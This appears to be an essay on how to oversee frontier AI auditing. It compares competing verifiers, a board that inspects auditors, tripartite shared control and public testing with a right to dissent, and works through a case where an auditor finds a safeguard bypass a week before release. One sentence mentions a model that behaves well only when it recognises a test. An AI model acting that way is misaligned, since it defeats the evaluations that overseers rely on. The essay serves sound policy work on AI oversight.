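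Verifiers of frontier models do not yet depend on one another, because each would examine a different developer. They could become more dependent further down the supply chain. Suppose one verifier approves a model, and 30 others approve medical, legal and banking products built on it. A serious fault in the model could embarrass all 30, so they would have reason to complain if the model's verifier were lenient. A law could encourage such complaints by requiring each product's certificate to name the verifier of the underlying model.

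Some faults are easier to notice than others. Users will notice a customer-service program that invents refund policies, but not a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Recalls are also less useful for AI than for food, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but not one it has already released for download.

Competition therefore suits ordinary AI products better than catastrophic risks. Fathom, the leading campaigner for independent verifiers, partly agrees. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It adds that a competitive market fits the voluntary system "more naturally".

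### One board that inspects the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a board that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This design has the best record outside AI, based on the PCAOB's moderate success in financial auditing. It also divides power, because the board would judge the auditors' work but leave them to decide whether a particular model is safe.

The paper also recommends standard contracts, to stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction. Directors, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while the public would see a summary or a redacted version. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a related body that would provide funding as well as accreditation.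 Combining the two could free auditors from depending on their clients, but it would make them depend heavily on whoever ran the clearinghouse.

A board with public authority depends on the government of the day, as the PCAOB showed when it lost most of its members. Decisions about AI models have already raised suspicions of favouritism. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes how the Trump administration restricted exports of an Anthropic model, then lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe. It asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the company fell out with the Department of War, and warns that politicised decisions could also let more dangerous models reach the market.

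A government gains less by controlling a board that inspects auditors than by controlling one that approves models. New board members could tell inspectors to be gentler, but they couldn't clear a favoured company's model directly. They could also threaten to revoke an auditor's accreditation, so the law would need to limit the grounds for doing so and require the board to publish its reasons. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund separate public assessments of how good the auditors are. Those assessments might reveal that the board had stopped looking for bad audits, if the assessors could see enough of the auditors' work.

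A weakened board would still do damage, but probably slowly, because the auditors would keep their staff, methods and reputations for some time. The delay would help only if a later government repaired the board.

### A seat for the people at risk

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue in *Responsive Regulation* that regulators often get better results by cooperating with companies than by punishing every minor breach, but that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulators, co-written by Braithwaite, found that they were more cooperative if they dealt with few companies, regulated a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors and hired many of them from that industry. A frontier AI regulator would probably meet most of these conditions.

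One proposed solution is "tripartism", which brings a third party into the relationship between regulator and company. A union, consumer association or other group would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. In a factory, for example, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector and receive the report. If the inspector ignored a dangerous machine, the representative could pursue the case independently.

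The group makes collusion more expensive because the company now has to win over everyone who could enforce the law. If winning over each body costs L and there are N groups besides the regulator, capture pays only when

gain from cheating > (N + 1) × L

Ayres and Braithwaite use an example from the political scientist John Scholz, in which a factory spends $2 million a year if it cooperates with a flexible regulator, but only $1 million if it evades the rules and the regulator looks away. Suppose capturing the regulator costs $600,000, so the factory still comes out ahead. If it must also win over an environmental group at the same price, the total rises to $1.2 million, which is more than the $1 million it saves by evading the rules.

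The real cost could be higher still, because members can replace a leader who has sold out, or leave and start a new group, and the company would then have to pay again. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "contestable guardianship". It is their answer to the question of who guards the guardians, which otherwise leads to one layer of supervisors after another.

The model assumes that a company buys influence from one body at a time, but real influence is often subtler. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* criticises Ayres and Braithwaite for taking too little account of the many ways interest groups exert it. An AI safety group might share donors, friends and assumptions with the developers it watches. A developer that persuaded one such group might persuade them all at no extra cost, in which case (N + 1) × L would greatly overstate the price of capture.

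Choosing the group is also much harder for AI than for a factory, where the people at risk work in the building and can elect a representative. A frontier model could affect almost anyone, including people in other countries. Ayres and Braithwaite's earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), mentions two possible ways to choose. Political parties could tell voters before an election which groups they would give a seat. Alternatively, every citizen could receive a voucher to direct public money to a group, and the groups that collected the most would get seats. Vouchers would give the chosen groups a real claim to public support, but they would also favour groups that are good at publicity, which may not be the ones that understand AI.

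Some groups may be too hostile to developers. A campaign that raises money from conflict might sue a developer that is behaving well. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding groups makes this worse, because a group that cannot tell whether a company is complying does best by attacking either way. With full information, it can save its lawsuits for real violations. Its members can also see what it has achieved through negotiation, so it has less need for dramatic gestures.

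The evidence for this reply is thin, and Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical". They cite Scholz's study of 34 American states, which found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. But Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, which is far less than having a part in decisions, and poor enforcement may itself cause complaints. The Bangladesh Accord, which unions and clothing brands ran jointly, is more encouraging, but it was easier there than it is with AI to say who was at risk and what a repair would involve.

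### Public testing with a right to dissent

A government could also test the models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that because there are roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. Government scientists would not depend on developers as clients, and a government can give them a legal right to access the models, while private evaluators have to negotiate for access.

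Governments struggle to hire enough experts, and many people distrust government. The American testing centre's long pause in publishing reports gives sceptics good reason for doubt.

The remedy for distrust would be to bring in scientists from outside government and guarantee that they can publish their disagreements. A reader who distrusts the president could then see whether these scientists supported the official verdict. A unanimous finding from scientists with different employers and political views would be more persuasive than an agency's endorsement, and disagreement among them would show how uncertain the evidence is.

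Many researchers already want similar protections for evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks companies to use several evaluation organisations with different expertise. Evaluators would keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and be free to report how they disagree with each other and with company staff. A public testing body could adopt the same rules. It would also need to appoint its outside scientists for fixed terms, since a scientist who hopes for reappointment may hesitate to embarrass the minister who decides.

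A right to dissent does less to solve the shortage of experts. The body could borrow specialists from universities and evaluation groups for a few months at a time, but private auditors would want the same people. A country that tried all four designs at once might end up with four weak institutions, so it would probably do better to share one pool of testers among the four.

### A fault found a week before release

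Suppose an auditor discovers that a simple trick bypasses a new model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The developer plans to release the model in a week, and millions of customers are waiting for it. The developer's executives say that few people would find the trick and that engineers can fix the problem after the launch.

| Design | Who learns of the fault? | Who can delay release? | Who could suppress the finding? |
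|---|---|---|---|
| Competing verifiers | Verifier and developer; government too if the licence requires a report | Verifier, if its licence allows; otherwise an agency or court | Verifier and developer together |
| Board that inspects auditors | Auditor, executives and directors; the board may find out months later | A regulator or court with separate powers | Auditor and developer, until an inspector opens the file |
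| Shared control | Regulator, developer and the affected group | Regulator, or a court at the group's request | All of them acting together |
| Public testing | Public scientists and developer | Agency, if the law lets it | Ministers, unless the scientists can publish |

Even when verifiers compete, the developer has no time to hire a more lenient one and repeat the tests. But it can hint that it will not renew the verifier's contract, so the verifier should have to report the fault to the government immediately. Under the draft Great American AI Act, according to Fathom, a verifier that found an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to stop the release. A judge would then have a few days to understand a question on which experts may disagree.

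A board that inspects auditors mostly checks finished audits, so it can do little at the moment an auditor finds a problem. But an auditor who expects inspectors to read the file has reason not to bury the finding. The auditor can also refuse its approval, which matters if customers, insurers or government buyers insist on a current audit. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true, so that the developer couldn't keep advertising an earlier clean report.

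With shared control, the affected group could go to court within days even if the regulator preferred to wait. But the trick is dangerous, and the chance of a leak rises with every person who knows it, so probably only a few of the group's representatives, with security clearance, could see everything. They could not tell their members exactly what they had seen, which would make it harder for members to notice if their representatives had been won over.

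How well public testing works depends largely on whether developers can release a model if the scientists haven't finished testing it within the allotted week. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposal under which federal evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed a deadline. Such a rule gives developers a reason to welcome an understaffed agency. If developers instead had to wait until the tests were finished, they would want the agency well staffed and might lobby to increase its budget. The drawback would be queues like those at Europe's medical device certifiers, at least until the budget grew.

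The leading proposals differ on this power. Fathom reports that Anthropic's June framework would let the government block or deter the release of a model with unacceptable risks, while OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role. In this example, the executives who want to launch on Monday would make the final decision under OpenAI's version.

Letting more bodies stop a release makes warnings harder to suppress but false alarms more common. Suppose that a regulator, an auditor and a citizens' group each stay silent about a real danger 20% of the time, and each object to a harmless model 10% of the time. If they decide independently and any one of them can stop the launch, a real danger gets through less than 1% of the time, but a harmless model is blocked 27% of the time. A law could limit the harm from false alarms by letting any of the three pause a release for a few days,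 while requiring an agency or court to approve a longer pause and publish its reasons.
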